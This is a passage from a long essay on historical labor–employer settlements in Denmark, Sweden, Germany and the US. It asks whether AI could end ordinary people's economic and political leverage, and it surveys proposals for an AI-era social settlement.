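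In the spring of 1899 a small dispute between joiners and their employers spread, and in May the employers' association locked out workers across the building and metal trades, a number historians usually put at about 40,000. *Septemberforliget 125 år* (Jespersen and Bredde, 2024) describes rising child mortality and a busy trade for pawnbrokers during what people called the Hunger War. It ended on September 5 with an agreement between the national employers' and workers' organizations.

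| What employers got | What unions got |
|---|---|
| The right to direct and distribute work | Recognition, and the right of workers to organize |
| No strikes while an agreement was in force | No lockouts while an agreement was in force |
| Advance notice of a strike, and a three-quarters vote for it | Advance notice of a lockout, under the same voting rule |
| National organizations that answered for their members | A seat for those organizations in later talks about labor law |

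The employers had also asked that all future agreements be national, the Auckland Star's *Labour Troubles* reported that week. This demand is the best evidence that they wanted more than to defeat the unions, because an employer who only wants weak unions prefers to deal with them one town at a time. Eurofound's *September Compromise marks 100th anniversary* (1999) says that the employers aimed to stop the unions' scattered strikes and secure their own right to run the workplace, and that the result was a strategic victory for them that also served the unions. Arbejdermuseet, however, says that the employers set out to break the young union movement.

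Both accounts may be right, but about different months. In June the employers would probably have accepted a collapse of the unions. By September the unions had not collapsed, and the employers had reason to value a national body that could hold its members to a contract. The compromise therefore resulted partly from the unions' strength, as well as from the employers' interests.

The promise not to strike would have meant little without a way to enforce it. In 1908 a joint committee drew up standard rules for settling disputes, and in 1910 a permanent arbitration court followed, which could fine either side for breaking an agreement. The ban on stoppages while an agreement is running still stood in the 1960 version, which *Labour Lore and Labour Law* (1963) prints in English. Due and Madsen (1999), in *Septemberforliget og den danske model*, think that hardly any other event did more than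 the September Compromise to shape Danish society in the twentieth century.

### Sweden from the general strike to Saltsjöbaden

Swedish unions and employers had struck a similar bargain in 1906, but their disputes continued. In 1909 employers responded to a series of wage disputes with lockouts. The union confederation, LO, called a general strike, and some 300,000 people stopped work. The unions lost, and LO's membership fell by about half within two years, but strikes and lockouts in Sweden stayed at record levels until the early 1930s.

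The employers' victory over the unions in 1909 did not stop individual groups of workers from striking, and it left nobody on the workers' side who could make them stop. The state tried to stop the strikes itself with a 1928 law, passed over the unions' protests, that banned strikes during a contract and created a labor court. In 1931 soldiers shot dead five people at a demonstration against strikebreakers in Ådalen, in the north.

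After the Social Democrats took office in 1932, unions worried that further laws would limit strikes, and employers worried about how a labor government might use them. A government bill to regulate labor conflicts failed in parliament in 1935, and the employers' confederation, SAF, opened talks with LO. They signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement, named after a resort near Stockholm, on December 20, 1938.

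The agreement set out how the two sides must negotiate before any stoppage, required notice of dismissals, and limited strikes and lockouts that hurt third parties or essential services. Many of its rules on conflict came from the failed bill. It left employers in charge of the workplace and did not set wage levels.

LO had to change its rules to carry out the agreement. Its leaders could now cut off strike pay to a member union that refused a settlement they had proposed. They could also forbid a strike by more than 3 percent of a union's members, and union boards got the power to settle a dispute even if the members voted against it. The Transport Workers' Union compared signing the agreement to committing suicide for fear of death. Employers gained an opponent that could keep its promises, but Swedish workers had less say over their own strikes.

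By the early 1960s, wage bargaining in both Denmark and Sweden had become highly centralized, according to the political scientist Torben Iversen. National organizations agreed to hold back wages and prices, and governments expanded public services and education. Employers got predictable costs, while workers got jobs and services. The Danish public sector almost doubled in size during the 1960s.

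### Did employers want the welfare state?

The American political scientist Peter Swenson has made the strongest case that governments and employers needed workers' cooperation. In *Bringing Capital Back In, or Social Democracy Reconsidered* (1991), he argues that Danish and Swedish employers accepted decades of Social Democratic government because they benefited from it, not because they were weak. Exporters of machinery and steel had to match foreign prices, but construction firms did not. High wages for building workers raised exporters' costs and drew workers away from them. Exporters and lower-paid metalworkers therefore both stood to gain from a central body that could restrain building workers' wages. Swenson's main example is the Swedish building strike of 1933–34, which the new government and the union confederation LO helped to end on terms that the building workers disliked.

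His later work extends the argument to social insurance. With full employment, firms compete for scarce workers by offering pensions and sick pay. A state scheme that covers everyone takes those benefits out of the competition, so employers might welcome it.

Korpi argues that this view mistakes employers' consent to reforms for a desire for them. He sorts the parties to any reform into protagonists, who put it on the agenda; consenters, who join in later; and antagonists, who keep opposing it. He finds that employers were almost never protagonists. Swenson himself found that employers rarely started reforms in Sweden or the United States, so the two agree on this fact.

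Korpi's archival evidence undermines the idea that employers were content. From 1933 to 1953, the heads of Sweden's five largest multinational companies ran a private Directors' Club that tried to get the Social Democrats out of office. Most of their firms were exporters, the group that Swenson places on the other side. From 1942, a wider circle secretly channeled money from SAF's strike-fighting funds to the Conservative and Liberal parties. Sigfrid Edström, who chaired SAF and signed the Saltsjöbaden Agreement for the employers, belonged to both groups. Employers could still find the agreement useful while wanting the Social Democrats out of office.

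Swenson and Korpi also disagree about the Swedish pension reform of 1946. Swenson notes that employers opposed an income test that some leading Social Democrats favored, which makes the employers look generous. Korpi replies that after the 1944 election every party had accepted much higher pensions, and the only question left was whether to exclude better-off people, many of whom voted Conservative.

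Hacker and Pierson (2002) make this a general warning in *Business Power and Social Policy*. People choose among the options still open to them, so their choice does not reveal what they would have wanted without those limits. Employers may also come to support a law after losing the fight against it, because they have rebuilt their plans around it or because the firms it hurt have closed. To show that employers caused a reform, a historian needs evidence of what they wanted before it looked inevitable.

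Before the 1930s, American states made most social policy, and a firm could threaten to move to another state. States passed the laws that business liked. In 1910, 95 percent of the employers who received a questionnaire from the National Association of Manufacturers favored automatic compensation for workplace accidents, which spared them unpredictable lawsuits, and such laws spread quickly. State old-age pensions offered employers only costs, and about 1,000 people nationwide received one in 1929. The Depression then shifted social policy to the federal government, where the threat to relocate carried less weight. Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935, and many employers later accepted it.

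Korpi finds a similar order in Europe, where countries typically introduced accident insurance first and sickness insurance second. Unemployment insurance came last in most countries and first in none. We would expect this order if employers had slowed the laws that improved a worker's fallback. It fits poorly with the rival theory that employers who need specialized skills will favor unemployment insurance because it makes workers willing to learn a trade that only one industry uses.

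Iversen and Soskice (2009), who helped develop that theory, argued in reply to Korpi that countries where guilds and local cooperation were strong before industrialization later developed both coordinated employers and voting systems that favored redistribution. If so, strong unions and cooperative employers share an older cause, and neither side's case studies from the 1930s can separate the two.

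Treating bargaining rules and social insurance separately resolves part of the disagreement. Danish employers locked out 40,000 people in a dispute that ended with national bargaining, so it is hard to call them reluctant consenters to it. Korpi has the better evidence on unemployment insurance and state pensions, because employers mostly resisted these until they had lost.

Employers also left central wage bargaining when it stopped suiting them. Iversen found that from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, bargaining became much less centralized in Denmark and Sweden, while Norway and Austria largely kept their systems. He attributes the decline in Denmark and Sweden partly to new production methods. Engineering firms wanted to pay more for skilled and flexible workers, and central agreements had narrowed pay gaps too much to allow it.

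Politics also weakened the settlement in Sweden. In 1976 LO proposed funds under union control that would gradually buy shares in private companies. In 1980 SAF called a general lockout, one of the largest in any country's history, and between 1983 and 1985 business leaders marched against a much weaker version of the funds. The engineering employers signed a separate deal with the metalworkers' union in 1983, and SAF closed its central bargaining office in 1990. The Saltsjöbaden rules on strikes survived, and a 1997 manufacturing agreement restored some coordination of pay.

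### The Stinnes–Legien Agreement

The German agreement of 1918 was much shorter-lived. Industrialists and union leaders had been talking since October about how to absorb the returning soldiers. In early November the talks stalled because employers refused to shorten the working day or drop the company-backed associations they used against the unions. On November 9 revolution brought down the emperor, and workers' and soldiers' councils took over many cities. Six days later Hugo Stinnes, who owned mines and steelworks, signed the agreement for the employers and Carl Legien signed for the unions.

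Employers recognized the unions, accepted collective bargaining and the eight-hour day, agreed to workers' committees in firms with more than 50 employees, and guaranteed returning soldiers their old jobs. In exchange, the unions in effect accepted private ownership when many of their members wanted the state to take over heavy industry. The two sides also created a joint body, the Central Working Group, to settle later disputes and keep government officials out of the transition to a peacetime economy.

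Fear of revolution explains the timing, since employers conceded in a week what they had refused for decades. But the unions also offered help that employers could not get elsewhere. They could persuade workers to stay at their jobs, and they opposed the councils that wanted to take over the factories. Employers had added a condition that the eight-hour day would become permanent only if other industrial countries adopted it too, which suggests that they were already thinking about a way out of the commitment.

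Both the fear and the need faded as the army and volunteer units crushed the radical left in 1919 and 1920 and the soldiers found work. The inflation of 1923 then ruined the unions' finances, and many members left. That December the government allowed longer working days, and the Central Working Group broke up over hours in 1924. The terms that parliament had written into law, such as elected works councils, lasted until the Nazis abolished free unions in 1933. Danish employers also signed under pressure, but they needed protection from local strikes every year.

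### When armies and firms need fewer people

Scheve and Stasavage think technology made mass war possible, because railways let governments move and supply armies of millions, and is now ending it, because weapons that strike precisely from a distance make such armies less useful. They therefore expect the strongest argument for taxing the rich to stay weak. The economist Bryan Caplan welcomes this conclusion in *Taxing the Rich*, on his blog Bet On It, writing that high taxes on the rich "won't be coming back" in developed countries. But the war in Ukraine, in which both sides have mobilized hundreds of thousands of soldiers, suggests that mass armies are not yet obsolete.

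The prediction depends on why conscription mattered. If governments taxed the rich because they needed willing soldiers, a state that fights with drones has no such reason to tax them. But if voters supported these taxes because the state had treated people unequally, other kinds of favoritism could lead them to demand the same. In the nineteenth century, supporters of income tax argued that it made up for taxes on food and other goods, which fell mainly on the poor. A government that enriched the owners of a new technology with subsidies or protection might face a similar argument. But Scheve and Stasavage warn that such arguments "cannot be invented out of thin air", and subsidies are a weaker grievance than deaths in war.

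Danish employers in 1899 and Swedish employers in 1938 settled because they wanted protection from strikes, which a firm that can run without workers doesn't need. The bargain can also fail while firms still need workers. Swedish engineering firms in 1983 needed skilled workers most, and they preferred a separate deal to one that covered everybody. Firms that came to depend on a few specialists would probably offer them good terms and leave other workers out.

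Swenson argues that employers supported the Scandinavian settlements because they profited from them. If so, their support should end when the profit does. If they consented because they kept losing elections, as Korpi argues, a majority of voters could still hold them to a settlement after they had stopped needing the workers.

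## The case that AI breaks the precedent

Some writers on AI accept much of the history behind the four explanations but doubt that a majority of voters could hold owners to a settlement for long once nobody needed the voters' work. They think employers and governments bargained because they depended on ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that AI could end all three kinds of dependence at about the same time.

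### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that states, companies and other large organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from good schools, roads and courts because they make its citizens more productive. Silicon Valley companies have paid engineers huge salaries and even done their laundry because the engineers could leave. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work without people, would remove the first reason and, Drago and Laine think, weaken the second.

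Drago and Laine named the "intelligence curse" after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by oil has little reason to educate its people, because it doesn't need to tax their wages. Drago and Laine think AI resembles oil more than it resembles the steam engine, because it takes enormous capital to produce and is controlled by a few organizations, which can earn money from it without employing many people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials, and have some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out.

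They also suggest that the share of government revenue coming from taxes on AI companies and their customers could show whether the curse is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the AI share grew as large as the oil share in those countries, governments would have less reason to care what their citizens earn.

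*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to culture as well as to economies and states. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being needed, since no army or tax system has ever worked without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. In their scenario, people lose this influence without any AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone, as firms replace staff with cheaper AI, ministries automate offices, and rivals who refuse to do the same fall behind.

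Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people are richer than today but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

A common objection is that firms need customers and so cannot let everyone become poor. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, expects firms to produce more while fewer people can afford to buy. In the paper's formula, the pay of the remaining workers rises as their number falls, so the formula doesn't produce the wage collapse the paper describes, but the question about customers doesn't depend on it. Drago and Laine answer the objection by arguing that companies can sell to each other and that rich owners have their own projects, such as settling Mars. They are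 probably right that an economy could run this way. No single firm would gain by paying its workers extra so that they could shop, because the workers would spend most of the money elsewhere.

### What AI would do to each source of leverage

On the first view, wages recovered after 1850 because railways and heavy industry created new tasks that people did better than machines. AI might learn new tasks as quickly as people do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and lets machines move up the ranking. Wages may rise forever if enough harder tasks always remain, but they collapse if there is a limit to the tasks people can do and machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation happens faster than new capital is built, which is close to Allen's explanation of Engels' pause.

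Kulveit and colleagues draw a simplified version in which wages grow at first, then collapse before AI takes over the last task, so rising pay in the early years would not refute the argument. They also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to learn. This would be the reverse of the spread of American high schools in the early twentieth century.

On the second view, workers gained because they could stop production. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose this leverage when employers can use AI instead of workers, and the bargaining formula shows how much they could lose. As before, a worker and a firm produce 100 together and the worker's fallback is 40. The wage is 40 plus a share β of the surplus. If the worker joins a strong union, β rises from one half to three quarters.

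| What the firm could earn without the worker | Surplus | Wage when β is ½ | Wage when β is ¾ | Gain from the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 | None | No deal | No deal | 0 |

The same union is worth six times as much to the worker when the firm has no machine as when it has one that earns 50. Even a union that won the entire surplus could get only 50 from the firm with the machine, less than the 70 a worker earned before the machine with a β of one half. With β at one half, a government payment that raised the worker's fallback from 40 to 50 would add 5 to the wage at either firm. At the firm with the machine, however, any larger payment would end the job, because the two sides would already have no surplus left to share. So as machines improve, workers have less to gain from organizing against their employer and more to gain from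 politics.

Miners in 1950 and dockworkers in 1960 could demand compensation for consenting to new machines. An employer whose AI runs in another company's data center may never need its workers' consent, and a sit-down strike like the one at Flint would be hard to repeat in that data center.

On the third view, rulers shared power because they feared revolt. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments depend on their soldiers and police. A government cannot anger these forces or their families too much, and individual soldiers can refuse an order, as many Germans did in 1918. AI could run much of the surveillance and many of the weapons, and might detect a protest before it grew.

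In the invented example that illustrated Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolt always succeeded and was worth 40 to a poor family, while rulers could offer payments worth at most 19 where threats were rare. If surveillance and drones cut a revolt's chance of success to 40 percent, its expected value falls to 16, so rulers can keep power by paying people off in dangerous years. If the chance falls to zero, they don't need to pay at all.

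These numbers only illustrate the logic. Whether AI would favor governments over crowds is uncertain, since protesters could use it too. Drago and Laine add that a regime that offers welfare under threat of revolt could later return to repression, which is the commitment problem.

On the fourth view, governments and employers made concessions because they needed willing soldiers and workers. Drago and Laine take an ancient example from a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot fighters could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large parts of the population, so massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less concentrated and economic inequality fell. AI weapons would resemble bronze if only a few governments or companies could afford them. The example is suggestive at best,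 because ancient societies differed in many other ways. It does help explain why good intentions might not be enough, because a state that spent heavily on its citizens could lose out to a rival that spent the money on AI.

Earlier machines usually left people some other source of leverage, such as arson for the farm laborers of 1830 or the vote for Swedish union members after their defeat in 1909. If AI weakened all four sources of leverage at once, people could not use one to regain another. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about redistribution. A government that taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but it would depend less on taxing its citizens' work, while they would depend on it for their income.

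All this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while employers still needed many people, the old forms of leverage would be weaker but still exist.

### Why labor's share of income could fall to zero

Economists have worked out how far AI would have to go before work stopped being a major source of income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, divide production into two parts. One is physical capital, such as buildings, robots and computer chips. The other is the thinking that directs it, which people and AI both supply. Their formulas for each side's income imply that:

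people's earnings ÷ AI's earnings = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × (*H* ÷ *A*)^ω

Here *H* is the amount of human thinking, *A* is the amount done by AI, and *b* is the weight of human thinking in production. The result depends mainly on ω. If ω is negative, some essential tasks need people, and output cannot grow without limit unless people do more of them. If ω is between 0 and 1, AI can do every essential task alone. The table shows what people earn for each dollar that AI earns when *b* is one half.

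| | AI does as much as people | AI does 100 times as much | AI does 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still essential (ω = −1) | $1 | $100 | $10,000 |
| People no longer essential (ω = ½) | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |

In the first row, AI does nearly all the work but earns almost nothing, because the human step has become the scarce one. If every building design needed a person's approval, cheap AI could produce millions of designs, but builders would compete for the few people who could approve them. The price of approvals would rise, and the price of designs would fall faster than their number grew. This resembles Baumol's cost disease, in which work that machines cannot speed up becomes ever more expensive compared with everything else.

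In the second row, AI can also approve the designs, so nobody would pay a person more for an approval than it costs to get one from AI. The supply of AI keeps growing and the supply of human thinking does not, so labor's share of national income tends to zero. AI software's share eventually tends to zero as well, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of a program. Physical capital becomes the scarce input, and nearly all income goes to the owners of chips, robots and other machines.

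This would make incomes much more unequal, because the ability to work is spread more evenly than capital. In America, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies.

In the model, labor's long-run share is just as large when only some essential tasks need people as when all of them do, because workers move into the remaining tasks and earn high pay there. Growiec and colleagues expect inequality to rise for a while when only some are automated, then fall back toward its old level. They therefore expect the precedent to break only when the last essential task is automated, much later than many warnings about automation suggest. In practice, workers might find it as hard to move into new tasks as the handloom weavers did.

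Labor's share of income can fall toward zero without wages doing the same. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. In the model, a person's wage tends toward the value of the computing power their work saves. Average wages end up higher than before AI, but they stop growing with the economy, which expands as fast as its computing power. If people earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and income grows to 10,000 while their pay stays at 60, their share falls from 60 percent to 0.6 percent.

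The result does not include a date. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By that rough measure, eight billion brains still have at least tens of thousands of times the computing power of all the world's computers.

In Restrepo's model, workers could also earn a decent living but have almost no leverage from striking once AI can do every essential task. Before that point, people and machines multiply each other's output, so a strike can bring production close to zero. Afterward, their outputs add together. If all workers stopped, the economy would lose only what they themselves produced, which is 60 out of 10,000 in the example.

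### Tasks that AI may never take over

Some economists doubt that AI will take over every essential task. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning has been easier to automate than everyday physical skills. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) proves that if one essential physical task cannot be automated, labor keeps a fixed share of income equal to the weight of physical work in production. If that weight is 30 percent, workers get 30 percent of income, however much computing power there is.

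The proof holds, but it assumes that no amount of computing power could do the task. If robots could do it with enough computing power, even a very large amount, Restrepo's result would hold again as computing power became abundant.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is checking. AI agents can produce far more than people can verify, and unverified work may look valuable while doing damage. People who can tell good work from bad would remain scarce and well paid. One strength of this argument is that it applies to office work, where AI is advancing fastest. It fails if AI becomes good enough at checking other AI for buyers to trust the result.

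Any bottlenecks that remain may protect only the people who work in them. Growiec and colleagues expect pay to rise in essential jobs that are hard to automate, while other workers earn only what it would cost to replace them. A few million indispensable technicians could win excellent terms for themselves alone, as the fully registered dockworkers did in 1960.

### Demand for human service

Many people would rather have a human teacher, nurse or priest. Restrepo takes this preference seriously but thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if a system that was as good as the world's best therapists and knew you perfectly were available at any hour. Some people surely would, because part of what they want is another person's attention.

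Restrepo expects some human work to survive even without that preference. He separates "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which it can leave at a fixed level. Bottleneck work might include food, energy, science and national security, while supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality and judicial work. Fortune (2026) reported that he thinks much of today's work may never be automated because growth does not depend on it.

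That would help employment but not workers' bargaining power. By definition, the economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, so the people who do it gain little leverage by threatening to stop. Their pay is also limited, because employers would automate the work if it became too expensive. Human service would preserve labor's share only if people wanted it so much that they kept spending a constant fraction of their growing incomes on it, whatever machines could provide.

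Drago and Laine make a different objection. Parents may well want human teachers, but a government that no longer gains from educated workers has less reason to pay for teachers. This assumes the government is indifferent to parents, which it usually isn't while they can vote, so the objection depends on whether elections would still matter.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will soon do nearly everything. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its main effects to take decades, because companies have to turn new abilities into products, customers have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change. They expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing part of their work supervising AI.

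Their best example is software, the field in which AI has advanced furthest. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, building it, and checking and taking responsibility for the result. AI has greatly shortened the building step. In one study of 100,000 developers, AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more software releases. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. Engineers in that position would have leverage, because a crane can't run while its operator is on strike.

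Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if AI could one day check its own work, societies could still choose to keep people accountable through law, shared norms and policy. Hospitals and banks already work under such rules. But a law that reserves decisions for people depends on support from voters, or from professions with enough influence to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect firms and countries without the rule to outcompete those with it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that careless use of AI is dangerous for the firms themselves, which is true while the systems remain unreliable.

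The thesis that AI is a normal technology is strongest on timing. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to it, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to past technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that parts of their framework may eventually need revising and that they do not know what comes after the world they describe. Drago and Laine also expect change to speed up gradually rather than overnight, so the two sides disagree less about the next few years than about where the process ends.

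A slow transition would matter a great deal, because workers who still have leverage could use it to win terms that last after that leverage is gone. But British workers gained little from time alone during Engels' pause, and the dockworkers of 1960 gained because they bargained early.

### Votes without wages

People without jobs can still vote, and governments take care to protect pensioners' incomes. If most people lost their jobs, most voters would want to tax the owners of AI, and they would have enough votes to win. This reply does not depend on what AI can do, so it goes further than any argument about remaining jobs. Drago and Laine partly accept it, writing that democracy is "likely a necessary precondition" for breaking the curse.

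Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft and interpret laws, and voters might find the results too complicated to judge. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes, work or cooperation would also lose less by ignoring them or restricting their rights. Rulers have taken voting rights away before, as France's did in 1850.

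The comparison with pensioners is also weaker than it looks. Pensioners are a minority, most of them worked for decades, and younger people have an interest in the system because their parents rely on it and they expect to rely on it themselves. No country has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody's work was needed, although some oil states come close enough to offer evidence.

However, taking the vote away is harder now than it was in 1850. Established democracies have courts, parties and officials whose careers depend on elections, and a government that canceled an election would need many of them to cooperate. This protection is strong while people staff the courts, ministries and police, but it would weaken if AI took over those jobs. How far the vote can replace workers' bargaining power therefore depends partly on whether governments automate their offices and armed forces before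 voters secure a share of the gains.

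## Three proposed routes to an AI-era settlement

To secure a share of AI's gains while they still have leverage, voters and workers need somebody to propose terms and somebody else who can hold the owners of AI to them. Several groups have published proposals but disagree about who should write a settlement and when. Two AI companies have released their own drafts. Policy institutes sympathetic to unions want to rebuild workers' bargaining power first, so that workers can negotiate the terms. The political economist Andrew Hall expects a lasting bargain only after large numbers of people demand one.

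### The companies' drafts

On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes the paper's account of earlier upheavals. OpenAI credits the Progressive Era and the New Deal with adapting the social contract to electricity, the combustion engine and mass production, through labor protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. It thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the smartest humans, will need a more ambitious response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the same comparison with the New Deal.

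OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes eleven ideas on the economy and nine on safety, such as audits of the most capable models and plans for containing a dangerous one. Six months earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had published nine ideas in *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). They came mostly from outside economists and policy experts, and Anthropic said they did not necessarily represent its own positions.

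| Subject | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A public wealth fund that invests in AI companies and other firms and could pay the returns to every citizen | National wealth funds with stakes in AI |
| Taxes | A shift toward taxing capital and gains from AI | Taxes on computing power or AI output, a value-added tax, a low-rate tax on business wealth, fewer corporate loopholes |
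| People who lose work | Cash, training and wage insurance that expand automatically when disruption passes a set level; benefits that follow workers between jobs | Aid modeled on the program for workers hurt by foreign trade, at first about $700 million a year |
| People in work | Better pay and benefits or shorter hours from productivity gains; more jobs in care and education | Subsidies, perhaps $10,000 a year, for employers that create trainee positions; tax changes that favor training |
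| Say over AI | Formal input for workers into how employers use AI; public input into how companies design it | Not among the nine ideas |
| Building | Faster expansion of the power grid | Faster permits for data centers and power lines |

The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI also suggested pilots of a 32-hour working week. OpenAI's paper leaves open how to fill the wealth fund, but Altman has proposed elsewhere that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares. If a company issued new shares to do this and the fund sold none, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and 39 percent after twenty.

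Both lists offer more money than control. A right to give input is much weaker than a right to bargain, because a company can hear its workers out and still do as it planned. The autoworkers made a similar trade in the Treaty of Detroit, but they had a union that could strike when the contract ran out.

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework whose terms depend on the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent unemployment, the framework would give Americans investment accounts, funded partly from shares in AI companies, and wage insurance, which tops up the income of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. At about 10 percent, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and support rules that slow job losses. These rules would have to bind every firm equally, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. If unemployment passed all historical peaks,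 governments might need new taxes and a universal basic income, though Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

The investment accounts are the best reason to set terms early. At a return of 5 percent a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $1,280 in five years and $4,320 in thirty. If a government opened accounts only after the jobs had gone, they would be worth little when people needed them. Anthropic accepts that, for the same reason, accounts opened today could not make up for permanent job losses in the next few years.

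Critics doubt the motives behind such papers. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, treats the document as self-promotion by a company under pressure from competitors and an approaching stock market listing. Fortune (2026) reported critics who saw the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". Even if the companies are sincere, their proposals bind nobody. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas a starting point for discussion. The company had received more than 400 responses by June 9 and offered research grants of up to $100,000, but it did not commit to paying anything into the fund. Anthropic announced an initial $200 million for research on AI and the economy alongside its framework, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*, and wrote that it was willing to pay its fair share of taxes,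 without naming a figure. This is the commitment problem again, since a company can withdraw its offer at any time.

The two companies also disagree about how large the problem is. In May 2026, about seven weeks after the OpenAI paper, Altman told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong", as TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'* reported. He now thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely. The same week, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the Vatican of "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Altman's change of mind weakens the case for immediate payments more than the case for terms that take effect only when disruption passes a threshold, because those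 terms cost little if the jobs survive.

Gardels concedes that companies will serve their own interests, but argues that they have filled a gap left by politicians with no big ideas. He thinks elected governments should now take over the proposals and rework them. History gives him some support, since the Beveridge Report and the Belgian pact of 1944 both existed before a government was ready to act on them. But the industry behind the upheaval did not write either plan alone. Bismarck's insurance laws are a closer precedent for terms handed down from above, and they lasted but did not win workers away from the socialists.

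In December 2026 a task force of the chipmaker Nvidia and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, published another industry-backed draft, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*. It includes proposals to support workers through possible disruption.

### Rebuilding worker power first

The institutes that prioritize bargaining power interpret the New Deal much as power resources theory does, so they think a new settlement needs new organization before a list of benefits. In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) recalls that around 1950 the Congress of Industrial Organizations, the autoworkers' federation, wanted a say in "the manner in which technological change is introduced" and protection for people who lost their jobs, and did not try to stop new machines. Union membership has since fallen from about a third of American workers to about a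 tenth, and a shrinking share of the unemployed claim benefits.

He proposes to repair both at once. American states now run unemployment insurance. Under his plan, which he calls Solidarity Insurance, unions and other worker groups could also run funds once the government had certified them as genuine labor organizations. A worker could choose the state fund or a union's fund, and payroll contributions would go to the chosen fund, with federal subsidies on top. The union's fund would pay benefits, help the worker find a job and arrange retraining.

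The plan would bring unions new members as well as a new task. American unions normally reach workers by winning workplace elections, a slow process that employers often fight. A union-run fund could reach a laid-off programmer whose employer never had a union. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden have long given unions a large part in unemployment insurance, a design economists call the Ghent system, and all three have far higher rates of union membership than the United States. In a poll that Hertel-Fernandez cites, at least half of voters backed the plan after hearing arguments on both sides. The group that published his essay also commissioned the poll, so the figure probably overstates support a little.

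Other proposals concern bargaining. American unions mostly negotiate with one company at a time, while sectoral bargaining sets common standards for a whole industry, as Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* explains. *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, a November 2026 Roosevelt Institute brief by Patrick Oakford, pairs sectoral bargaining with industry standard boards. On these boards, representatives of workers, employers and usually the public set minimum terms for an industry, whether or not its workers have a union. California created one for fast food in 2023.

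If a single union gets one company to agree to keep staff or share its savings from AI, a rival that has made no such promise can undercut that company. Bargaining for a whole industry addresses this problem. Anthropic cites the same risk of undercutting as its reason for wanting rules on the pace of job losses to cover every firm. Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* says that high union membership alone has sometimes not been enough to protect workers when technology changed.

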